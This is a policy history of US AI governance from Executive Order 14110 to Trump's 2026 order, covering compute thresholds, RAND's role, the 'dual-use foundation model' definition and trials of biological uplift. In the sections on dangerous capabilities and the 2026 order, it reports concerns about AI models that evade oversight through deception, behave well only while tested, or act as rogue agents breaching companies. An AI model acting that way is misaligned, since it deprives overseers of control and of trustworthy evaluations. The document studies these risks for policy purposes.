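The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards laboratory, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence events, and on whether a model could copy itself or spread. This left a gap, because a company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The self-copying test is close to Dafoe's worry about systems whose goals differ from ours, a concern that had played no part in the export rules.

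The duty to report clusters applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, who had to give each cluster's location and total computing power. Brundage and colleagues had suggested a database of much the same information in 2018, though theirs would have been global and at least partly public.

Biden left it to the Commerce Secretary to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and to update the limits regularly. In the meantime the duty applied to:

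- any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations;
- any model whose developer trained it mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10²³ operations;
- any cluster in a single data centre whose machines exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

### How large the limits were

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which the company released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training run took about

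6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is a little over a third of the limit, so Meta would not have had to report the training run. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4, at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, was further below the limit. When Biden signed the order, nobody outside the companies knew of a model large enough to qualify, so the reporting requirement in effect applied to the next generation of models.

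The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ FLOP. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at a third of their top speed, would pass it in three and a half days, which a well-equipped university could manage. Even so, the threshold would not have covered AlphaFold 2, the best-known biological model, which took less compute than that.

The limit for clusters was equivalent to about 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an Nvidia H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, that many H100s would draw more than 125 megawatts before cooling. But the order did not specify how many bits an operation had to use. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a cautious lawyer might have advised reporting a cluster of 50,000 H100s.

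The reporting thresholds for models and clusters were also poorly matched. A company with 20,000 H100s running at a third of their top speed could train a model past 10²⁶ operations in under six months, and it would have to report the model but not the cluster.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress had passed no law requiring such reports, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents have mostly used the act to make factories fill government orders first. It also lets the government collect information from industry, and BIS uses that power to survey companies the armed forces depend on. BIS later proposed to collect the AI reports through these surveys, according to a law firm's note on the legal commentary site Mondaq. The free-market Mercatus Center pointed out that Biden had used a Cold War defence law in an order largely about broader harms such as discrimination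 and lost jobs.

The Defense Production Act concerns supply, which makes it an odd basis for requiring safety reports. Biden's executive order dealt with this by stating that the reports were meant to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". A model that can be stolen, or that fails dangerously, is arguably not available for defence in any useful sense. This argument works well for questions about security and reliability, but less well for asking whether a model can influence virtual events.

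Two and a half years earlier, in *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer and colleagues had ranked the act eighth of their ten tools. They considered its use on AI "unlikely outside of substantial rise in national security concerns". Those concerns did rise, so the forecast has held up better than the low ranking suggests. But the uses they considered were priority for government chips and recruiting AI researchers into a civilian reserve of industry experts, for which they doubted many would volunteer. Their summary of the tools gave keeping AI technology available for national security as the motive for using the act. They listed gaining insight into particular AI projects as a motive for funding research. Biden used the act to gain that insight, but justified doing so as a way to keep the technology available.

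Two people connected with the review were later close to the decision. Saif Khan co-wrote the review while at CSET, and by October 2023 he was advising the Commerce Secretary, who had to carry out the order. There is no public evidence that he drafted section 4.2. Fischer and colleagues also thank Matheny for his comments, and in 2023 he recommended the same act to the Senate. This is a documented link between the Oxford programme and the idea of applying the act to AI, but not between the programme and the reporting duty, which is missing from the uses described in the review's summary.

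### What had changed by 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Legislators could try the technology themselves. By October 2023, AI regulation had become one of the most popular subjects in Congress, according to Matsakis (2023) in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*.

The concern about security also became more specific. In 2019 Matheny had called AI systems "brittle and fragile". In April 2023, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023), he told senators there was a grave risk that people would use large models to develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons" and large-scale disinformation. Fischer and colleagues' condition had been met, partly through the efforts of Matheny, who had read their review and now had a remedy to propose.

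### What RAND's witnesses proposed

Matheny testified to Congress at least three times between March and June 2023, and the idea of a reporting duty developed over the course of that testimony. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he suggested only that the government consider a regulatory framework. He also asked it to treat AI hardware as critical infrastructure, which someone could steal or subvert, and to consider tracking "where high-performance computing hardware goes and what it is being used for".

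Matheny (2023) was much more definite on 19 April. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters, training runs and trained models. He wanted to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors". His example thresholds were 1,000 chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run and 100 billion weights for a model.

Matheny stated his limit in bit operations, while Biden's order counted operations regardless of how many bits each used. If Matheny was counting as BIS had in its chip rule, by multiplying operations by the number of bits in each, his limit comes to about 6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits, which is slightly stricter than the order's limit even though the figure he gave was ten times larger.

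In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) repeated the proposal to a House committee on 22 June. The threshold for training runs was now 10²⁶ operations, the figure Biden adopted four months later. Matheny no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act. He now wanted to prevent accidental as well as deliberate misuse, and he asked for research on agents that would keep to a set of values in every situation, a problem much closer to Dafoe's agenda than to counterterrorism. He also made a commercial case for safety, arguing that customers would trust safe American products and that the country could lose its lead after a major accident, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

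Alstott (2023) had asked for more than the order required. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. He suggested requiring developers to protect their models from theft starting at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold he described as several times larger than any system yet made. An independent assessor would examine these models before, during and after training, and the government could hold back any that were not safe enough.

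| | Training run | Cluster | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 10²⁷ bit operations | 1,000 chips | Defense Production Act |
| Matheny, June 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | 1,000 chips | None named |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | 10,000 chips | None named |
| Executive order, October 2023 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biological models) | 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s | Defense Production Act |

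The table shows that Biden was much more lenient about clusters than either witness. Matheny's proposal was also broader because it covered trained models with more than 100 billion weights. Under it, Meta would have had to report Llama 3.1, even though the training run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is only modest evidence that officials followed RAND, because it is the next power of ten above GPT-4's training compute and two groups could easily have chosen it separately. Coincidence is a less likely explanation for the whole package, combining an old defence law, which the Oxford programme had thought an unlikely tool, with a duty to report both clusters and training runs.

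Oxford's influence is less visible. Neither witness had belonged to the programme. Matheny's footnotes cite a Stanford index, a translation of China's AI plan and a RAND study, and Alstott's cite only Matheny. GovAI researchers helped write a paper on regulating frontier AI, but it came out in July, too late to be a published source for Matheny's June figure. However, people who already know a literature may not cite it in three pages of testimony.

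### Did the order adopt all six recommendations?

Senator Cruz wrote in his letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony.

| Recommendation, September 2023 | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters above 10,000 chips report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone doing a very large computation | Owners of much larger clusters report them; Commerce proposes rules for identifying foreign cloud customers | In part |
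| Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft | Developers describe whatever protection they have | As a report only |
| An independent assessor examines these models, and unsafe ones may be held back | Developers report their own test results; agencies write guidance and build testing tools | Testing in part; no power to hold models back |
| Companies and agencies can share safety problems in a legal safe harbour | An advisory board on critical infrastructure gives advice on subjects including incidents | No general safe harbour |
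| Companies that sell gene synthesis or the machines for it must check their customers | The White House science office sets up a screening framework, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow | In part |
| Suppliers must screen genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for pathogens | The same framework, with no length given in the order | In part |

Cruz was nearly right about the subjects, since the order dealt with at least five of the six. But it adopted none of the recommendations in full, and it left out the part of most of them that would have bound companies. For example, Alstott wanted developers to have good security, while Biden only asked them to describe the security they had.

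The greatest difference is that section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a model's release. A developer had to report alarming test results but could then release the model without waiting for approval. Alstott compared his independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, which requires a company to get the agency's approval before launching.

Alstott had been working on a stronger version, a licensing proposal, since the spring, and he emailed it out on 19 April, the day of Matheny's second testimony. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he meant the licences to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. The article also says that Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. In his written testimony to that committee in June, Matheny asked for reports, risk assessments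 and tests but not licences, so he may have raised licensing when members questioned him.

The law probably explains most of the change from licences to reports. Biden could impose a reporting duty without Congress because BIS can use its survey power to ask companies questions, but a general licensing system for AI models would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their own legislative framework, which Congress did not pass.

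The timing also weakens Cruz's comparison, because officials had probably drafted much of the order by the time Alstott testified. The overlap may mean that he was repeating what RAND had already suggested to the White House in private, or that he knew what officials were planning and endorsed it.

### RAND's account of its role

RAND does not deny that it helped with the order. According to Cruz, who relies on a December 2023 Politico article, Matheny acknowledged shortly before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported more substantial help, with RAND's senior information scientist (the post Alstott held) and several colleagues supplying written drafts, particularly for section 4. RAND has since said that Matheny himself had no role in crafting the order.

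DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday also defended the principle, saying that RAND exists to research critical subjects and share what it finds. Biden's staff would certainly have been unwise to set technical limits without consulting technical experts.

Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, interviewed the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon, who had obtained a recording of a meeting at RAND. Some employees there said they were worried that, since taking Open Philanthropy's money, RAND had become a way of putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. Bordelon was more troubled by Matheny and Alstott's ties to a movement with links to the leading AI companies than by their move straight from the White House to a think tank that still worked closely with it, which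 he did not think unusual. He also said that Open Philanthropy's money made other experts reluctant to criticise the focus on existential risk.

Politico quoted an AI researcher who drew a useful distinction, which Liberty Nation, a conservative news site, repeated. A think tank provides technical assistance when it helps officials write up their own priorities, but it becomes an "influence operation", in the researcher's words, when it is the first to recommend the main provisions. RAND's modest description of its work as initial recommendations is damaging by this standard, because provisions originate in such recommendations. Still, "influence operation" is a loaded term for advice that officials could ignore, and they seem to have ignored it on licensing and the size of clusters.

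No public record shows which sentences RAND supplied or whether White House staff had asked for them. Alstott and Matheny had worked in those offices until 2022 and may have been continuing an argument they began there. Even so, there is much stronger evidence of a think tank's influence on section 4.2 than of Oxford's part in the export controls. Earlier testimony included the same law and the same figure, and RAND has acknowledged that it made recommendations.

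### The proposed rule of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposal to make the duty permanent on 11 September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have amended the bureau's regulations on industrial surveys. It kept the threshold for a training run at 10²⁶ operations. For clusters, it kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the threshold for data exchange between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

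Four times a year, a company above either limit would email BIS to describe what it was doing and what it planned for the next six months. If it intended to start a large training run in May, it would tell BIS in the first quarter. BIS would then send questions on topics such as safety, reliability and national security risks, and the company would have 30 days to answer, according to a second law firm's note on Mondaq. BIS asked for comments on the quarterly schedule, the technical limits and how it should store the answers. Locke Lord (2024), a law firm, advised clients that the Defense Production Act would keep their reports confidential, so outside researchers would have learned little from them.

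BIS explained the rule mainly in terms of defence. According to Paul, Weiss, another law firm, the aim was to protect national security and the competitiveness of the defence industry. Locke Lord thought that BIS intended to limit exports of the models. BIS had to tie the rule to defence because of the act it was using, just as it had needed to link chips to weapons in 2022. The rule still included questions about safety for American developers.

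### Revocation and a voluntary replacement

BIS had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, which ended the reporting duty. Three days later he told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

Trump took up a related idea on 2 June 2026, when he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that officials will decide which models the order covers through classified tests of what the models can do in cyber operations, rather than by how much compute their training used. Developers may then give the government 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it. According to Washington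 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), an earlier outline had suggested 90 days, and the final text explicitly rules out licences.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, supported it too, but told Fortune (2026) that the administration had discovered "the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". That is only partly fair, because Biden's reporting duty was compulsory and covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves, while Trump's scheme is voluntary and concentrates on hacking. Trump's scheme may still give officials a closer look at the models that companies do submit, because officials can test them directly instead of reading the developer's account.

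The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. That intervention was far stronger than anything in section 4.2 and did not depend on a compute threshold.

### The number in state law

California adopted the threshold after Washington had dropped it. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill with the same threshold the year before. SB 53 may not last, because several proposals in Congress would override state AI laws unless they are "generally applicable". According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and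 “Generally Applicable” Laws*, a court would be unlikely to consider the law generally applicable, because its requirements apply specifically to AI companies.

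## Dangerous capabilities and the "dual-use foundation model"

A compute threshold measures only the size of a training run, so somebody has to test the finished model to learn whether anyone could do serious harm with it. In the months before President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, researchers linked to the Oxford programme published two papers on what testers should look for. Part of the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" matches one of them almost word for word.

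### Frontier risk in 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), the fuller account of testing, came out in May. Its 21 authors included Garfinkel and Anderljung of GovAI, Jade Leung of OpenAI and, listed last, Dafoe, who had moved to Google DeepMind.

They started from how developers build general-purpose models. A model's abilities emerge during training instead of being written in one at a time, and the developer may not notice all of them. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better. A developer might similarly train a model that is good at deceiving people or designing weapons without intending to.

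A dangerous capability causes harm if a person misuses it, or if the model uses it against its developer's wishes, which researchers call misalignment. Shevlane and colleagues therefore wanted separate tests for what a model can do and what it tends to do. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: attacking computer systems, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself out of its developer's control. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Extreme harm meant tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or an upheaval such as a war between states.

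In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave regulators three reasons to single out the most capable models: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and the capabilities can spread quickly. Researchers close to the Oxford programme in 2023 understood frontier risk as the severe harm that could follow from these three problems. Seven people co-wrote both papers.

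Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged that testing could fail. A model that recognises a test might behave well until the test is over. A developer might train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests. Sharing results could also show a company that it was falling behind and tempt it to cut corners on safety. Dafoe had long worried about this kind of racing.

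But they left racing itself, along with other "structural risks", outside the paper's scope. These harms depend mainly on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, so testing a single model reveals little about them. Dafoe's 2018 agenda described four routes to catastrophe: an AI-equipped dictatorship, a preventive war, a slow surrender of values under competition, and the building of systems whose goals do not match human values. Only the last fits easily into such a test. The researchers had narrowed the agenda themselves, months before the White House took up any of it.

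### The definition, clause by clause

The text in the Federal Register first requires a model to learn from broad data, have at least tens of billions of weights and be useful in a wide range of contexts. Such a model generally learns by self-supervision, which means it predicts parts of its training data instead of relying on labels that people have added. Much of this wording comes from researchers at Stanford, who coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and Anderljung and colleagues use the same description.

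The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The executive order gives three examples of such tasks, compared with the four that Anderljung and colleagues had given.

| | *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 | Did the government already treat it as a security problem? |
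|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Lets a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons | Makes it much easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes |
| Cyber attack | Unprecedented offensive abilities that could cause catastrophe | Powerful attacks on many kinds of target, by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically | Yes |
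| Human control | Evades control through deception and obfuscation | Permits evasion of control or oversight through deception or obfuscation | No |
| Disinformation | Produces and spreads highly persuasive messages tailored to each person | Not in the definition | Partly |

In the weapons clause, officials fitted a concern of researchers into an existing category. American military and emergency planners have long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN. Anderljung and colleagues mention only biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are a less natural concern for this kind of model, because the main obstacle to building one is getting the fissile material, not learning the physics. Their inclusion in the order suggests that officials used the standard list.

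The cyber clause also covers a subject familiar to the administration, which already had a military command and a civilian agency for it. Officials worded the clause more narrowly than the researchers did, specifying the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws. Anderljung and colleagues describe this activity in a footnote, where they add that it might end up helping defenders more than attackers.

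The order's last example is a model permitting "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had written "Evading human control through means of deception or obfuscation". The fear of losing control of AI, which Dafoe had listed among his catastrophes in 2018, thus entered an American legal definition. The clause does not mention a model's goals, and "permitting" could cover both a person who uses a model to evade oversight and a model that evades it unprompted. Still, no department had responsibility for AI that escapes its operators' control, and few officials would have written the clause unless they had read, or talked to, people who worried about models doing so unprompted.

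Two groups could easily list "biological weapons" and "cyber attack" independently, but they are much less likely to both write "through means of deception" followed by "obfuscation", in lists that share two other items and an emphasis on non-experts. This is better evidence of transmission than anything that connects the Oxford programme with the chip controls, but it does not show who carried the phrase, and no public document names the person who drafted the definition. Anderljung, at GovAI, was a corresponding author, but the other lead authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the Brookings Institution and a British think tank, and any of them could have written the phrase in the paper. RAND staff, who made recommendations for the order, could have copied it, as could a White House official who read the paper. One of the paper's 24 authors, Tantum Collins, seems to be the Teddy Collins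 whom Buchanan named among the early believers in compute at the White House.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous abilities, and this affects how to read the later experiments. A chatbot that refuses to discuss anthrax could still be a dual-use foundation model. The officials wanted to know what a model could do for someone who got past the refusals, perhaps by stealing the weights.

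### The concerns that dropped out

Disinformation is the clearest omission, because it was on the researchers' list and Matheny had raised it with senators in April 2023. Biden promised methods for labelling AI-generated content in the order's opening principles, and the temporary reporting duty covered any tests a company had run on using software to influence events. But the ability to persuade people did not make a model dual-use. Free speech may be the reason, since a government that treats persuasive text as a security threat will soon have to decide whose text counts as one. Even though the definition left persuasion out, Senator Cruz accused RAND and the administration of censorship the following year.

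Several of the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed are also missing, including political strategy, long-term planning and building other AI systems. The three examples follow the words "such as", so an official could have added the missing ones later. Small specialised models are harder to add, because the definition requires broad data and tens of billions of weights. A biology model that learns only from protein sequences would usually meet neither requirement, and the order covered such models only through its separate, lower compute threshold. Anderljung and colleagues had also excluded narrow models, and thought more targeted rules would suit them better.

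The definition doesn't mention a race between companies or countries. That concern had already disappeared from the research papers, as had Dafoe's hope for international institutions. Biden's policy closely resembled the 2023 papers in that it addressed similar dangers, relied on testing models, and sought to restrain American developers. But its remedy was weaker. Shevlane and colleagues thought that alarming results should delay or halt a training run and that policymakers should make outside audits compulsory, whereas Biden asked companies to report their results.

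### RAND tests the biological threat

When Biden signed the order, there was little experimental evidence that language models helped anyone make weapons. A preliminary RAND report published that October found that models could produce worrying text, but left the practical effect to later research, according to the copy of RAND's summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*.

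In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the later research in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They recruited researchers to play attackers and randomly gave some teams a language model. The attackers in their four scenarios were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a foreign terrorist faction and a private military company. Three teams of three people worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two models from the summer of 2023, called LLM A and LLM B in the report. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan an attack.

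Four biologists and four security experts marked the plans from 1, for a hopeless plan, to 9, for a flawless one. They gave initial marks, heard the harshest and most generous markers explain themselves, and marked again. RAND then combined the biological and operational marks as

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

This formula scores an unbalanced plan lower than an ordinary average would, because a terrorist with an ingenious delivery plan but no weapon to deliver is not very dangerous. In the third scenario, the team with LLM A earned 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. The ordinary average is 2.88, but the formula gives √5.625, or 2.37.

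| Viability out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models could help with. They also noted that of 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, 36 used a biological weapon, and the median number of deaths in those attacks was zero.

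However, twelve plans is a small sample. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 for the models' effect. RAND could therefore rule out a large improvement in the plans but not a moderate one.

Differences between people affected scores more than access to a model did. Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams, all with models, on the third scenario. Two knew little about either biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of experts at getting models to ignore their safeguards, had the highest score of any team, 5.24. Its members did well on the biology mainly by reading published research carefully, not by tricking the model. The markers did not formally discuss this team's plan, and their discussions of the other plans lowered those scores by more than half a point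 on average.

RAND's experiment measured what people got from models with safeguards in place, whereas the Biden administration's legal definition covered what a model could do regardless of its safeguards. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The result was reassuring about two products in 2023, but less reassuring about what someone could do with their weights after stealing them.

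The finding is also some evidence against the charge that RAND was promoting its funder's fears. Matheny had warned senators of a grave risk from AI-assisted biological weapons, and nine months later his own institution published a study that gave the warning little support.

### What later trials found

By 2026 researchers had run larger trials with better models. They found that models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer but much less with laboratory work.

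In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biological experience eight sets of questions and computer exercises relevant to biosecurity. Those with models from 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models did better than experts without them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage. Nearly 90 per cent of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, whereas RAND's teams had a very different experience with LLM A.

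Answering questions about a virus is very different from growing one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial that Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless stand-in. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction. Half could use leading models with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off.

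Only 5.2 per cent of the people with models completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. These were four people and five people, far too few to tell whether the groups differed. The people with models got further through most of the steps, and when Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

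Some readers took this as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. In the original analysis, 56 people with models had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them (21 per cent) had then succeeded, so the rest seemed to lack practical skill. But only 29 had actually used the right materials and method together, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from a model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well give a different result, though nobody has yet published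 one on this scale.

RAND's own publications have moved in the same direction. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that people overrate the importance of tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, and reports that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus. These case histories and conversations with the models show that instructions were available, but they don't show that a novice could have followed them, and the Active Site trial is a reason to keep that distinction. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised design software, which might spare an attacker some of the training. RAND has also applied the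 method to cyberattacks in a human trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026).

Companies now run similar trials before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small one in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection compared its model with Kimi K3, another company's model, instead of with the internet, and acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant. Comparing a new model with an existing one is a sensible way to learn whether one more release adds to the danger, but it is a poor way to measure the total danger because the baseline rises every time a better model comes out. If each model is only slightly more helpful than the one before, every release can pass while the total help available to an attacker keeps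 growing.

The weapons clause of 2023 therefore looks better founded than it did when RAND published its first trial. A model that brings novices up to expert level on written tasks has lowered one barrier. But the definition requires a model to "substantially" lower the barrier to making a weapon, and that still depends on how much it helps with laboratory work. The best controlled evidence on laboratory work comes from models more than a year old.

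### Testers in the Commerce Department

Soon after Biden signed the order, his government began to build its own capacity for testing, announcing a US AI Safety Institute within NIST on 1 November 2023. Britain was setting up a similar body at the same time. Both hired people who had written about dangerous capabilities that year. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, became the American institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Leung, who had worked in the Oxford programme and co-wrote both 2023 papers, became chief technology officer of the British one. Some of the people who proposed testing therefore also carried it out, which did not happen with the export controls.

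The institute could not compel companies to share their models, but in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. That November the two institutes reported on a joint test of an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Brent and McKelvey later used this model and two others for their argument about poliovirus.

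Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the institute the main point of contact for companies that wanted the government to test their models. The institute was to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days. Besides cyber attack and biological and chemical weapons, it was to examine whether a model could carry out malicious acts on its own and whether it could automate the development of other models with such abilities. The memorandum thus restored a capability that Shevlane and colleagues had listed but the 2023 definition had left out. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department's nuclear security administration took on classified tests in their own fields. Agencies that already dealt with these weapons were thus taking on much of the testing for dangerous capabilities, while the civilian institute kept the questions about autonomy.

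After revoking the 2023 order, Trump ordered his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The institute that Biden had created to look for dangers in American models survived, but in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He kept its voluntary agreements with companies and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. He did not mention evasion of human control. He also told it to assess foreign systems, and that September it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones.

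### The order of June 2026

The tests in Trump's voluntary scheme of June 2026 concern hacking. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order behind the scheme, lets a developer ask whether an unfinished model counts as a "covered frontier model". The government and the developer jointly choose which trusted partners receive the model after the government's 30 days with it, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get a similar tool.

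This is arguably a revival of the 2023 idea. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, and that it treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools. Testing what models can do is also closer to what Shevlane and colleagues proposed than Biden's compute threshold was. They also suggested a minimum period for outsiders to test a model before its release, which regulators might make compulsory. Trump's 30 days are a maximum, and a developer can decline altogether.

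The danger in the new order has a more immediate source. By 2026 models could find and exploit software flaws well enough to alarm people unfamiliar with GovAI's work. The administration that issued the order had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI policy, and *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a reversal. The order's other provisions cover hiring cybersecurity specialists and prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime. A government worried only about hackers could have produced all of this. But it would probably have found testing harder without the centre at Commerce, the agreements with companies and several years of published methods, so the older idea seems to have given the government some of the means to test models, but not its reason for doing so.

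Of the three examples in Biden's definition, only cyber attack determines which models the new scheme covers. The other two are biological weapons, on which the evidence had grown stronger since 2023, and evasion of human control, which was becoming harder to dismiss as speculation. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finalised the framework in August, only weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. When an agent breaks into a company on its own initiative, the problem is one of control as well as hacking. A test of hacking skill shows whether a model could do this, but not whether it would do it without being asked, which is why Shevlane and colleagues had proposed separate tests.

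Outsiders have had no way to check whether the framework goes further. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), companies are to share previews of powerful models before release. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the document in September. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting the output of such systems on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that others can verify. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model can attack would help attackers, and Shevlane and colleagues had themselves warned against publishing some results. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold the findings about a particular model than to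 withhold the rules for deciding which models to test.

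## Cloud customers, model weights and controls built into chips

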